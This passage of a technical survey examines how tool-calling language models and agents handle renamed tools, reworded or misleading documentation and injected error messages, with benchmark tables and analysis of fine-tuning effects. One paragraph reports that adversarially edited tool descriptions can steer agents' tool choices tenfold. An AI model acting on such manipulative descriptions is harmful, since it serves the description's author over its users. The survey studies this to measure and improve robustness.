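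Exact matching distorts some comparisons much more than others. Let A₀ and A₁ be the shares of calls that are correct in substance before and after a change, and m₀ and m₁ the shares of those correct calls that the scorer rejects for their wording. Then

measured gap = (1 − m₀)A₀ − (1 − m₁)A₁

Renaming a tool doesn't usually affect how a user writes the name of a city, so m₀ and m₁ should be about the same. If both are 10%, a real gap of 20 points appears as 18. Strict scoring then makes the model look worse overall but slightly understates its brittleness. Rewording the request, however, changes the values the model copies. If A stays at 95% but m rises from 2% to 15%, strict scoring shows a gap of about 12 points even though the model is just as good as before.

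Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor propose comparing values by meaning instead of exact wording. This would help with place names, but it could also accept real mistakes, since two flight numbers or dates can look almost identical and mean different things. The fair score is sometimes unclear. In an example from Tajdini and colleagues, a ride request contained the address "123 Hanoi Street", and the scorer rejected two models' answer of "123 Hanoi Street, Hanoi, Vietnam". The longer address would be correct if the user was in Hanoi, but the models may have guessed the city from the street name.

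Adding tools can expose another fault in the Berkeley leaderboard's released checker. For a test that originally had one tool, the checker compares the call with the first tool on the list. Tajdini and colleagues point out that if an experimenter adds a second tool, the checker can reject a correct call and accept a call to the wrong tool. They changed the checker to use the tool named in the reference answer.

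### Tracing a wrong argument to a wrong tool

Wording is less of a problem in ToolRobustBench, which Zheng and colleagues built from local tools with fixed outputs. Models succeeded on an average of 97.9% of its unchanged tasks, so strict matching can't be causing many failures there. The main test uses 16 of the benchmark's 40 tools and 48 starting tasks. It covers seven models and 14 kinds of change at three levels of severity, for a total of 15,456 records, including the unchanged versions.

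Three of the 14 kinds affect the interface: new tool names, more abstract descriptions, and wording that makes neighbouring tools look alike. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| Model | Unchanged | Light | Medium | Heavy | Points lost at heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 93.1 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 90.3 | 9.7 |
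| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 98.6 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 84.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 97.9 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 72.9 | 27.1 |

Light changes, such as a readable alias, hardly lower these models' scores. Heavy changes lower all of their scores, although none of the models is a narrowly trained tool caller. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 30 tasks with changed interfaces, and its score rose from 21 to 30 when they put readable aliases beside the altered names. The aliases restored the information that the changes had removed, so the result shows that the model could do the tasks and had failed because the interface was unclear.

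Most benchmarks record only the final error, which can be misleading about the cause. Suppose a user wants metro directions from a hotel to an exhibition, and the model calls a travel-time estimator instead of a route planner. If the model then fills in the estimator's arguments, the scorer may report a wrong argument. A developer who responded by working on argument filling would miss the original mistake, which was choosing the wrong tool.

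Zheng and colleagues try to find the earliest error. Their program checks in a fixed order whether there is a call, whether its format is valid, whether the tool exists and is the right one, whether the required arguments are present, whether their values match, and whether the result is correct. It then determines whether the error is one that the change should cause directly or one that could follow from an earlier mistake. In the second case, it traces the error back to the earliest step that could explain it. For changed interfaces, the program reassigned 35% of the 247 failures in this way. It attributed 89% of the 247 to choosing the wrong tool.

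The program applies fixed rules and cannot observe the model's reasoning, so its diagnoses are informed guesses about causes. Human annotators agreed with its main diagnosis in 81% of 86 comparable records. For confusing or indirect requests, it traced most apparent argument errors to the choice of tool. This implies that more reasoning about the arguments should not help, and GPT-5.4 mini's score stayed at 21 out of 30 when it was told to reason about them step by step.

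Changed interfaces did the least damage of the four kinds of change. On average, models succeeded 91.8% of the time when interfaces changed, 77.3% when requests changed, 68.8% when tools failed while running, and 45.5% when results were altered. So models usually found the right tool under a strange name but often went wrong when the tool returned incomplete or conflicting information.

The size of that difference depends on how harsh the researchers made each change. When they removed evidence from the returned result, success averaged 14.2%, but some of those tasks may have been impossible. A human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in only 7 of 20 heavily altered examples. Without this kind of change, success on altered results would still be the lowest, at about 56%.

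### Comparing tool-trained and general models

RoTBench's original results don't show a clear difference between tool-trained and general models. The two GPT models each lost 22 points on tool selection between the clean and union levels, while the four tool-trained models lost 12, 17, 22 and 27. ToolLLaMA was more sensitive than GPT-4 to random and reversed names, but NexusRaven was not.

*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a similarly mixed result. It tests phone assistants on requests that supply all the required details and on vaguer ones that supply only a few. Tool names stay the same, so this measures sensitivity to requests rather than interfaces. Accuracy was lower on the vaguer requests, by 9.6 points for Hammer2.1-7b, 24.7 for xLAM-7b and 26.9 for ToolACE-8B, all of which had specialized tool training. Among general models of similar size, it fell by 17.7 points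 for Qwen2.5-7B, 21.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 45.8 for Ministral 8B. Hammer's small loss needs some caution because the same group of researchers made the benchmark and the model.

Even a consistent difference would not show that tool training caused it. ToolLLaMA has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned from Llama 2, while NexusRaven has 13 billion and was fine-tuned from Code Llama. If NexusRaven handles random names better, the reason could be its size, its earlier training on code, or its tool training. Ye and colleagues also had to use a different prompt for NexusRaven because it writes calls in a different form.

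Comparing a recent general model with an old tool caller would also make two years of other progress look like an effect of general training. Qwen3.5-4B completed 53% of RoTBench's clean calls correctly in 2026, while GPT-4 completed 40% in the original study.

Testing Llama 2 beside ToolLLaMA would have removed many of these differences, but the results might still have been inconclusive. ToolLLaMA was fine-tuned from the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. That version may fail to write calls in the required format at all, and its scores would then be too low to show any brittleness. The Qwen models in the 2026 rerun avoid this problem because they could already call tools before ToolRL, but they were trained by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating recorded calls.

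## Benchmarks that rewrite descriptions and other tool metadata

AgentRobustBench, by Zhou and colleagues, includes one small Qwen model in three versions: before tool training, after training to imitate recorded calls, and after reinforcement learning. It also changes parts of the interface that RoTBench does not, including the wording of descriptions and the claims in them about a tool's cost and speed.

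### Four groups of changes

Zhou and colleagues, who called the benchmark RobustBench-TC in earlier versions, took 199 requests from five existing test collections, including RoTBench and the Berkeley leaderboard. They applied 22 kinds of change and tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the open models come from their own training recipe, ToolRL-DR. They link each kind of change to a published study or to a fault that developers reported in a public software project, although they acknowledge that four of the 22 have no exactly matching report. The 22 kinds fall into four groups. The last column gives the robustness gap averaged over all 21 models.

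| Group | What changes | Weather example | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos or new wording in the request, or new wording in the documentation | "Get the current weather for a city" becomes "Retrieve present conditions in a city" | 3 |
| Action | Extra tools, most of them with the same name as the correct one | A second `get_weather` with the wrong arguments | 15 |
| Reward | Misleading information about cost or speed, and a near-copy of the correct tool | `get_weather_Budget` joins the list but costs more | 41 |
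| Transition | An error message replaces the first result | "Tool execution timed out" | 29 |

The group names come from a mathematical framework for decision problems. "Reward" here means information that should help a model choose between similar tools, not the rewards a model receives in training.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

In the first group, which includes two changes to the user's request and two to the documentation, every model lost less than 5 points on average. Typos in the request caused most of the loss, lowering scores by 3 to 13 points. Rewriting the descriptions of tools or arguments lowered scores by at most 5 points, and eight models scored slightly higher with the rewritten tool descriptions. The margin of error on each of these differences is 8 to 10 points.

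The rewrites mostly preserved the original meaning. Zhou and colleagues had another model rate a sample of them from 1 to 5 for equivalence with the originals, and none scored below 3. But a few rewrites could cause errors. One changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure", which could lead a careful model to pass the wrong number.

Rewording can still change a borderline decision. In one case, a user wanted to book a meeting with all Tencent employees who were not travelling, and the only useful tool returned a list of an organization's members. A Qwen model called the tool as a first step when it saw the original description, but after reading the paraphrase it reasoned that the tool could not filter people by travel and called nothing. The scorer counted the missing call as a failure, though the tool couldn't do what the user had asked.

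These small losses don't show that the models used the descriptions. The tool names stayed the same, so a model that ignored every description would have lost nothing.

### One model with two kinds of training

The three versions of Qwen2.5-3B start from the same weights. The supervised version was trained to imitate about 4,000 examples of tool use, and another was trained on a set of similar size with ToolRL, the reinforcement learning recipe. The table gives each version's accuracy on the unchanged tasks and the points it lost in each group, with 95% margins of error.

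| | Before tool training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged tasks | 60.8 ± 7.0 | 59.8 ± 6.8 | 63.8 ± 6.5 |
| Lost to typos and rewording | 1.4 ± 7.6 | 1.9 ± 7.5 | 2.0 ± 7.5 |
| Lost to extra tools | 19.5 ± 7.5 | 18.4 ± 7.6 | 14.3 ± 7.5 |
| Lost to misleading metadata | 44.6 ± 7.4 | 44.3 ± 7.4 | 45.0 ± 7.3 |
| Lost to runtime errors | 23.7 ± 7.3 | 57.7 ± 6.8 | 31.5 ± 7.1 |

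When the wording of the documentation changed, the versions trained on tool calls lost about half a point more than the original model, far less than the margin of error. Misleading metadata hurt all three versions badly, but the model had this weakness before it was trained on tools. These results don't fit the simple claim that fine-tuning makes models brittle to changes in documentation.

A narrower claim could still be true. The reinforcement learning examples came from three collections with many different tools, while the argument that training rewards memorizing names applies best to small, fixed sets of tools. The test requests came from other collections, so a habit tied to one tool from training would rarely show. The wide margins could also hide an effect of several points.

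Supervised training did make the model much worse at recovering from errors. The test replaces the result of the first call with an error message and runs the model again. The model passes only if it then makes the correct call, which the supervised version did 1% to 3.5% of the time, depending on the error.

Making the same call again may not be sensible after two of the six errors, which are for rejected credentials or too many requests. A good assistant might instead ask for new credentials or wait. o4-mini recovered from those two errors less than 10% of the time, but from the other four 52% to 67% of the time. On the same four, the original Qwen model averaged 46%, the reinforcement-trained version 44% and the supervised version 3%. So the collapse after supervised training also appears where a retry is reasonable, while the smaller decline after reinforcement learning comes mostly from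 the other two errors.

The supervised model may have done badly because its examples contained no errors to recover from, but the reinforcement-trained model also learned from clean examples. Zhou and colleagues see the result as a reason to train models on their own attempts rather than on recorded ones.

### Misleading claims about cost and speed

The metadata tests usually add a preference to the user's message, such as "Please use a cost-effective option." They also add a near-copy of the correct tool to the tool list. In the failure that Zhou and colleagues describe as typical, the copy's name suggests that it is cheap or fast, but its description lists a higher cost. A model that relied on names would choose `get_weather_Budget` instead of the correct tool, `get_weather`, an error that Zhou and colleagues call name bias.

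They also ran versions in which the copy has only a neutral suffix, such as `get_weather_1`. Averaged over the 21 models, the suggestive suffixes lowered scores by 36 points and the neutral ones by 26. The ten-point difference is only a rough measure of how much a suggestive name adds to the drop, because the examples they print for both suggestive versions have the neutral suffix, so some cases may be mislabeled.

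Most of the loss remained even with neutral names. A model that picked between the two tools at random would keep about half of its original accuracy, or roughly 30% for the three small Qwen models. These models scored 21% to 39% with neutral suffixes, which is about what random choice would produce, and 13% to 21% with suggestive suffixes, which is worse. They seem to have ignored the cost information and followed suggestive names. o4-mini scored 55% to 61% with either kind of suffix, compared with 71% on unchanged tasks, so the text contains enough information to choose correctly most of the time.

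The overall loss of 41 points overstates real mistakes, because two of the six kinds of metadata change penalize reasonable calls. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil and the list contains `country_info.capital`. Zhou and colleagues add a tool with the abbreviated name `cou_info.cap` and accept only that tool as correct. The model called the original tool, which was still available and would have answered the question, and was marked wrong. They present this as a clear case of name bias, but nothing in the user's question favors the new tool. All 21 models scored between 4% and 22% on the two abbreviated versions. Without those versions, the average loss is 31 points.

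The three versions of Qwen2.5-3B still lose similar amounts on this fairer measure: 36 points before tool training, 39 after supervised training and 36 after reinforcement learning.

The user's added preference changes the interface and also makes the task harder, because the model must compare prices or response times, which the unchanged task never required. Its drop in performance therefore reflects both sensitivity to metadata and an inability to make that comparison.

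### Larger models

Larger models were more accurate on the unchanged tasks, but they were not consistently less affected by misleading metadata. The table shows Qwen3, a general family, and two families that other researchers trained from it with reinforcement learning on tool use. The first number in each cell is the loss of accuracy over all six kinds of metadata change, and the second leaves out the two kinds with abbreviated names.

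| Family | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 41 / 32 | 46 / 38 | 37 / 21 |
| MUA-RL | 40 / 30 | 33 / 23 | 40 / 30 |
| LoopTool | 43 / 31 | not tested | 51 / 41 |

Nearly every model fails the abbreviated versions, so including them hides some of the differences between models. On the other four kinds, the largest Qwen3 model clearly did better than the smaller ones. Its accuracy averaged 55%, compared with 37% and 38% for the two 32-billion-parameter models with tool training.

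This is AgentRobustBench's best evidence that tool training can weaken a model's use of documentation, but it is limited to one model size. At 8 billion parameters the three families did about equally well, and at 14 billion the tool-trained model lost less than the general one. The largest Qwen3 model also lost its advantage in the version that combined misleading cost claims with a suggestive name, where its score fell by 41 points.

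### Documentation that is wrong

A model can avoid the mistakes in the cost and speed tests by reading carefully, but some real documentation is false, and reading it carefully leads to mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite several cases from public software projects. In a test collection for airline assistants, one tool was described as searching for direct flights but actually searched for flights with one stop. On a log-search server, an argument's description gave "1h ago" as a default value. Models copied this value, but the program rejected it because only forms such as "-1h" were valid. Failures caused by false or stale documentation are therefore not evidence that a model has memorized an interface.

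Vague documentation is a milder fault. On one database server, nine similar tools had descriptions that barely distinguished them, and models picked the wrong one. The developers fixed this by stating when not to use each tool. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) notes that most research on tool use takes the documentation as given, although its contents vary substantially between collections. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) judges the descriptions on real Model Context Protocol servers by their correctness and completeness. If a benchmark starts from poor descriptions, the failures attributed to a model may include mistakes that a person reading the same text would also make.

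### Choosing between equivalent tools

Wording has a much larger effect when several tools could serve the request. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (earlier titled *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a tool with an edited description compete with the original version. The edits included assertive wording and claims that developers actively maintained the tool. They report that suitable edits brought a tool more than ten times as many calls from GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B as the original description did. If a model always calls exactly one of the two, a ratio of ten to one means the edited tool gets 91% of the calls.

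A simple calculation shows how the same models could be nearly indifferent to paraphrase in AgentRobustBench and so easy to sway here. Suppose a model gives two tools scores of s₁ and s₂ and chooses the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

With two identical tools, the scores are equal and p is 50%. An edit that adds 2.3 to one tool's score produces the ten-to-one ratio. If one tool instead fits the request far better and leads by 5 points, the model chooses it 99.3% of the time, and giving the other tool the same edit lowers that only to 93.7%. Real models may not combine fit and edits this simply, but the same edit should matter much more when the tools are nearly tied.

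Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured models' preferences among existing tools on RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each model answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

To measure how uneven the choices were, they compared each tool's share of the calls, pᵢ, with an even share of one fifth:

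bias = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/5|

This is the fraction of choices that would have to change for the five tools to be chosen equally often. It is 0% if a model uses all five equally and 80% if it always uses the same one. They applied the same formula to the five positions on the list.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards particular positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% |
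| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.0% | 33.6% |
| ToolLLaMA | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.9% | 50.4% |

ToolLLaMA is the only narrowly trained tool caller here, and the tools come from a RapidAPI collection that its developers assembled. Its preference for particular tools was weaker than that of five of the six general models, even though it could easily have learned to favour some. The weaker tool preference may partly reflect its fairly strong preference for certain positions, because the two columns aren't independent. A model that always took the first tool on the list would score 80% for position and 0% for tools, since the rotation puts each tool first equally often.

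Any of the five tools would do, so none of these choices is an error. A preference becomes a problem when the favoured tool is slow, expensive or unreliable.

To find out what drove the preferences, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled or swapped parts of the documentation. Scrambling only the description of the most popular tool in each group shifted 42% of Gemini's choices on average, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34%. Changing names alone had smaller and less consistent effects, and the pattern was the same for GPT-3.5. AgentRobustBench did find a name bias, but its names could match what the user asked for. A suffix such as `_Budget` fits a request for a cheap option, whereas a provider's brand name gives little reason to choose one of five weather services over another.

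Among the existing descriptions, the best predictor of how often models chose a tool was how closely its description resembled the request. All seven measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Promotional wording had little consistent effect. This is compatible with the tenfold increase that Faghih and colleagues found, because they wrote their edits to attract calls, while Blankenstein and colleagues looked for correlations across only 50 tools with their providers' original descriptions.

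Blankenstein and colleagues also tested whether familiarity alone makes a model prefer a tool. They continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with the documentation of one language-identification tool, with no recorded calls to imitate. The tool's share of calls within its group of five rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and to 12.8% by the end. The final share was about 20 times the original but still below the 20% that an even split would give.

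## The same models before and after training on tool traces

AgentRobustBench tested its models on requests from collections not used in training, but a model's habit of writing a particular tool name should show most clearly on the tools it was trained with. Gu and colleagues trained four general models on recordings from a set of simulated environments, then renamed the actions in the same environments and compared each trained model with its original version.

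Their method, PIPE, covers 16 environments. Six are from *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of agent tests. The other ten are from AgentGym, a similar collection that also supplies recordings for training. The environments include a household simulator (ALFWorld), a shopping site (WebShop), a science laboratory (SciWorld), a crafting game (TextCraft) and several kinds of database query. ALFWorld and WebShop appear in both collections, in different versions.

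### How PIPE renames actions

A program between the model and the environment replaces the original action names with new ones in the instructions and every later message. When the model writes a new name, the program translates it back before passing it on, so the environment runs exactly as before. The program rejects any action that uses an old name and returns an error.

Each model works through the tasks with the original names, with synonyms, and with meaningless symbols. In TextCraft, for example, `get`, `inventory` and `craft` become `take`, `bag` and `make`, and then `z1`, `z2` and `z3`. Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the meaning of the original. The summary figure is the average of the two renamed scores minus the original score:

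Δ = (synonym score + symbol score) / 2 − original score

This is the robustness gap with its sign reversed.

The rest of the instructions stay the same, but some action names are also ordinary words in those instructions, so the symbols replace them there too. The TextCraft prompt then includes the phrase "look-up the game z2 by z2", which hides the fact that `z2` is the inventory. The task is still possible, since untrained Qwen3-14B scored 75 with the original names and 81 with the symbols.

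In a few environments, PIPE changes only the output format and leaves the action names alone. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, it keeps the household commands and changes the two labels that the model writes before its reasoning and its action, first from `THOUGHT` and `ACTION` to `THINK` and `MOVE`, and then to `z1` and `z2`. AgentLM's fall there from 40 to 0 with the meaningless labels is therefore a response to the new format. In AgentGym's version of ALFWorld, PIPE does rename the commands, so `go to` becomes `navigate to`. In AgentGym's Wordle game, it changes only the label before each guess, and in SQLGym, a test of database queries, it changes only the tag that opens a block of code.

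### AgentLM and GPT-3.5 on the shopping site

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, made the AgentLM models by fine-tuning the chat versions of Llama 2 on a mix of general conversations and 1,866 recordings of successful task attempts, most of them by GPT-4. Of these recordings, 351 came from WebShop, a shopping site where the model searches for a product and clicks through pages and options. Its score depends on how well the item it buys fits the request.

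AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with the original names, `search` and `click`. (Zeng and colleagues give its size as 13 billion parameters.) Its score was 4.4 with the synonyms `query` and `select`, and 3.1 with symbols:

Δ = (4.4 + 3.1) / 2 − 61.2 = −57.45

GPT-3.5's score on the same site did not fall. Tajdini and colleagues found a similar drop in AgentLM-7B's score, from 78.9 to 5.5, with the synonyms `find` and `press`.

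The contrast with GPT-3.5 is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on the recordings. The right comparison for AgentLM would be Llama 2, though it would not have been very informative because Llama 2's scores could hardly have fallen. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, its 13-billion-parameter chat version scored 7.2 on WebShop and 2.0 on ALFWorld. Those figures do suggest that renaming two actions erased nearly all of AgentLM's gain on WebShop.

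That conclusion is only rough because the two test set-ups differ. Before any renaming, AgentLM-7B scored 84 on ALFWorld in Zeng and colleagues' tests but 5 in Gu and colleagues'. The cause of this gap isn't clear. If the later prompt was already unfamiliar to the model, most of the drop happened before PIPE changed the prompt.

### Qwen3 and Gemma 3 before and after training

The AgentGym experiment is much better evidence because it compares each model with itself before fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Each model made one pass through 14,350 AgentGym recordings from the ten environments. The table shows two environments with very different results. Each cell gives the scores with original names, synonyms and symbols, in that order.

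| Model | SciWorld, before | SciWorld, after | WebShop, before | WebShop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.3 / 41.9 / 41.7 | 82.2 / 53.0 / 51.2 | 28.3 / 11.6 / 16.1 | 85.8 / 50.6 / 75.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.7 / 35.8 / 29.7 | 84.7 / 57.1 / 50.6 | 16.0 / 15.6 / 10.9 | 86.5 / 78.0 / 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 / 55.3 / 50.8 | 86.2 / 67.1 / 59.5 | 10.8 / 13.3 / 14.6 | 86.4 / 80.4 / 84.7 |
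| Qwen3-14B | 54.6 / 51.2 / 50.3 | 81.2 / 65.5 / 54.5 | 9.6 / 9.4 / 9.7 | 88.9 / 84.0 / 81.8 |

On SciWorld, Qwen3-14B lost about 4 points to renaming before training and 21 points afterwards. The other three models lost 6 or 7 points before training and 23 to 31 afterwards. The test has 200 tasks, so chance would account for only about 10 points of any one of these losses, even on pessimistic assumptions. Each comparison uses the same starting model, so model size and age can't explain the larger losses after training, which leaves fine-tuning as the cause.

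The trained models still outperformed the untrained ones on the renamed version of SciWorld. Averaged over the two renamings, Qwen3-14B scored 50.8 before training and 60.0 after. That gain of 9.2 points is about a third of the 26.6 points that training added with the original names. For the other models, the share was between 30% and 46%. So a large part of what these models learned on SciWorld depended on the names.

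On WebShop, the models kept 85% to 92% of their gain from training after the renaming. Trained Qwen3-14B stayed above 80 under both renamings, while the untrained version scored below 10 whatever the names. The untrained models scored too low for the gaps in their scores to mean much, but the trained models' scores are enough to show that they had not just memorized the words `search` and `click`.

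*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) also found higher accuracy but lower retention after fine-tuning. When one of three tools changed, a base model kept 65% to 78% of its accuracy, and the same model after 800 steps of fine-tuning kept 50% to 69%. The fine-tuned model was still at least about twice as accurate as the base model in every case, although it called the old tool more often.

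### What the training cost

In the other AgentGym environments that allow a before-and-after comparison, renaming often affected scores less than training did. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B, again with original names, synonyms and symbols.

| Environment | Number of tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 100 | 75 / 68 / 81 | 73 / 61 / 77 |
| SQLGym | 200 | 8.5 / 10.5 / 10 | 16 / 17 / 16 |
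| Movie database | 20 | 90 / 90 / 85 | 95 / 90 / 80 |
| Weather tools | 20 | 75 / 60 / 60 | 60 / 55 / 45 |
| Maze | 25 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 32 / 16 / 28 |
| Wordle | 25 | 100 / 96 / 100 | 32 / 32 / 20 |

The untrained model solved all 25 mazes. After training on recordings that included 215 maze runs, it solved 8 with the tool names unchanged. Its Wordle score also fell sharply. Gemma 3 12B's score on the movie database dropped from 85 to 15. Imitating short recorded solutions may have displaced whatever longer reasoning these models used before, but we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

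A robustness gap may arise because a fine-tuned model memorized the old tool names, or because fine-tuning weakened its general ability to follow instructions or plan, which might make it handle new names badly even if it had memorized nothing. Reading what the models wrote when they failed can help tell these explanations apart.

### Repeating the old name

The trained model on the shopping site kept writing `click` instead of `press`, even though the error message named the correct action. When it tried to click on a colour, "delft", it received the message "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead." Its next action was to click on a size, "xx-large", and it received the same message.

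A trained model did the same in ALFWorld. It had to inspect a CD under a desk lamp, and the instructions gave `navigate to` as the action for moving around. It wrote `go to desk 1`, received an error message with the instruction to use `navigate to`, and then wrote `go to drawer 1`. In both cases the model kept the verb and changed the object of the action, as if its mistake had been where to click or walk.

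Gu and colleagues counted the actions in which each trained model wrote an old name. The table gives the average number per task, first with synonyms and then with symbols.

| Model after training | ALFWorld | SciWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.51 / 2.08 | 13.22 / 14.27 | 4.02 / 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.76 / 1.23 | 8.27 / 11.37 | 1.45 / 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 / 0.39 | 3.69 / 6.70 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
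| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 / 0.28 | 3.90 / 5.31 | 0.39 / 0.01 |

Before training, the same models averaged fewer than 0.5 old names per task in each of these cells, and usually close to zero. General damage from training, such as worse planning, wouldn't explain why a model writes `go to` when the prompt offers only `navigate to` or `z1`. Ordinary English knowledge wouldn't explain it either, because the untrained versions have just as much and hardly ever wrote `go to`.

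The counts also fit the scores quite closely. Gemma 3 4B scored much lower on WebShop with synonyms (50.6) than with symbols (75.0), and it wrote an old name about four times per task with synonyms and almost never with symbols. One possible reason is that the model associates `press` with `click` but doesn't associate `z2` with it. If so, a fine-tuned model can sometimes handle a meaningless name better than a sensible one, even though the meaningless name contains less information.

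An average of four old names per task could mean that the model slips four times in each task and recovers, or that it gets stuck in a loop in every fifth task, writing twenty old names there and none in the rest. Trained Qwen3-14B wrote an average of 3.9 old names per SciWorld task when the tools were renamed with synonyms, and still scored 65.5, so it must have recovered fairly often or looped in only a minority of tasks.

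Counting how often a model uses old names misses other effects of a rename. In AgentBench's database environment, the final answer goes under the label `Answer`, which PIPE changes to `Reply`. When asked how many medals the United States had won, one model used the new label correctly but never queried the table. It replied with the column heading, "Total", then invented two more questions from the user and answered them. The renaming seems to have disrupted the model's usual sequence of steps, although one printed example isn't enough to tell how common this was.

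In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure that involved no renaming. They trained a model on the Agent-FLAN data, another set of agent recordings, which includes ALFWorld, and then tested it in SciWorld. The model used ALFWorld's `go to` format to try to visit a drawer and a countertop, which exist in ALFWorld but not in SciWorld. In a text adventure game, it requested the list of valid actions, received it, and then repeated the same invalid action.

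### Old habits in untrained models

General models also tend to use familiar formats when the prompt specifies a different one. SQLGym requires a database query inside a code block, which usually opens with the tag `sql`. PIPE changes the tag to `query` or `z`. When the tag was `z`, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini still wrote `sql` about once per task, and untrained Qwen3-8B's score fell from 14.5 to 2.5. When the tag was `query`, untrained Gemma 3 4B wrote `sql` almost seven times per task. None of these models had been trained on AgentGym's recordings, but all of them must have seen many code blocks that open with `sql`.

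Fine-tuning weakened this habit in Gemma 3 4B, from 6.91 old tags per task to 0.41 when the tag was `query`. It made the habit much stronger in Qwen3-8B, from 0.81 to 9.56 when the tag was `z`. Models therefore have shortcuts even before training on tool traces. These are the shortcuts that ordinary text and code reward, and AgentGym's actions mostly don't trigger them.

GPT-5-mini is an exception that is harder to explain. Gu and colleagues class it among the models without trajectory training, yet its WebShop score collapsed when symbols replaced the names. Memorized names probably don't explain this, because GPT-5-mini almost never wrote an old name in the AgentGym tests with synonyms. A collapse after renaming therefore doesn't prove narrow training, which is a good reason to read the scores alongside the counts of old names.

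### Small tests and low starting scores

Several of the tests are small. AgentLM's ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 20 tasks, though Gu and colleagues list 50. Liu and colleagues provide a development set of 20 household tasks and a test set of 50, so the scores may come from the development set. If the WebShop scores do too, they rest on 80 tasks. Even then, AgentLM's fall of 57 points is far too large for chance to explain, but smaller differences on AgentBench deserve little weight.

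The same goes for the weather and movie tests in AgentGym, where one task is worth 5 points. Trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 60 to 45 and then 25 on the movie database, which is only three and seven tasks below its original score. It wrote no old names there. Each model also has only one trained version, and another training run on the same recordings could give a noticeably different gap, since Laya's reliance on names varied between runs.

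The Agent-FLAN models lost less than AgentLM in PIPE's tests, but their low starting scores limited how much they could lose. Fu and colleagues provide a better test of Agent-FLAN's training data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on it, and the resulting model solved 67.2% of ALFWorld's tasks. They also trained a version on AgentGym's recordings. Then they reworded the descriptions of ALFWorld's actions in several ways that kept the meaning. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the original wording and with four of the rewordings.

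| Model | Original | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Trained on AgentGym data | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Trained on Agent-FLAN data | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |

The model trained on Agent-FLAN data started with a high score and lost 15 to 46 points when the wording changed. It lost its whole lead over the general model under the first rewording, but was still nearly three times as accurate under the fourth. The loss varies so much with the wording that a single renaming would give a poor estimate of it. The table doesn't isolate the effect of training as cleanly as the AgentGym experiment does, because the two trained models started from the base model rather than from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

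### When training carries over to new names

In the final version of their paper, Gu and colleagues write that trajectory training "can amplify" reliance on familiar interfaces "in several environments". The results fit this limited claim better than a general rule. They suggest that a model can learn what each action means when there are few actions and many recorded examples, but falls back on surface patterns when there are many actions and few examples.

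The table sets AgentGym's statistics beside the counts of old names, averaged over the four trained models and both renamings.

| Environment | Recordings | Average rounds in a recording | Names changed | Recordings per name | Old names per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,120 | 19.9 | 26 | 82 | 8.3 |
| SQLGym | 3,000 | 1.0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1.9 |
| ALFWorld | 2,420 | 13.3 | 13 | 186 | 1.5 |
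| WebShop | 3,930 | 5.1 | 2 | 1,965 | 0.8 |
| TextCraft | 374 | 8.0 | 3 | 125 | 0.2 |
| BabyAI (grid navigation) | 810 | 5.7 | 8 | 101 | 0.2 |
| Weather tools | 311 | 5.5 | 19 | 16 | 0.0 |
| Movie database | 215 | 3.9 | 1 | 215 | 0 |
| Maze | 215 | 4.3 | 4 | 54 | 0 |
| Wordle | 955 | 4.2 | 1 | 955 | 0 |

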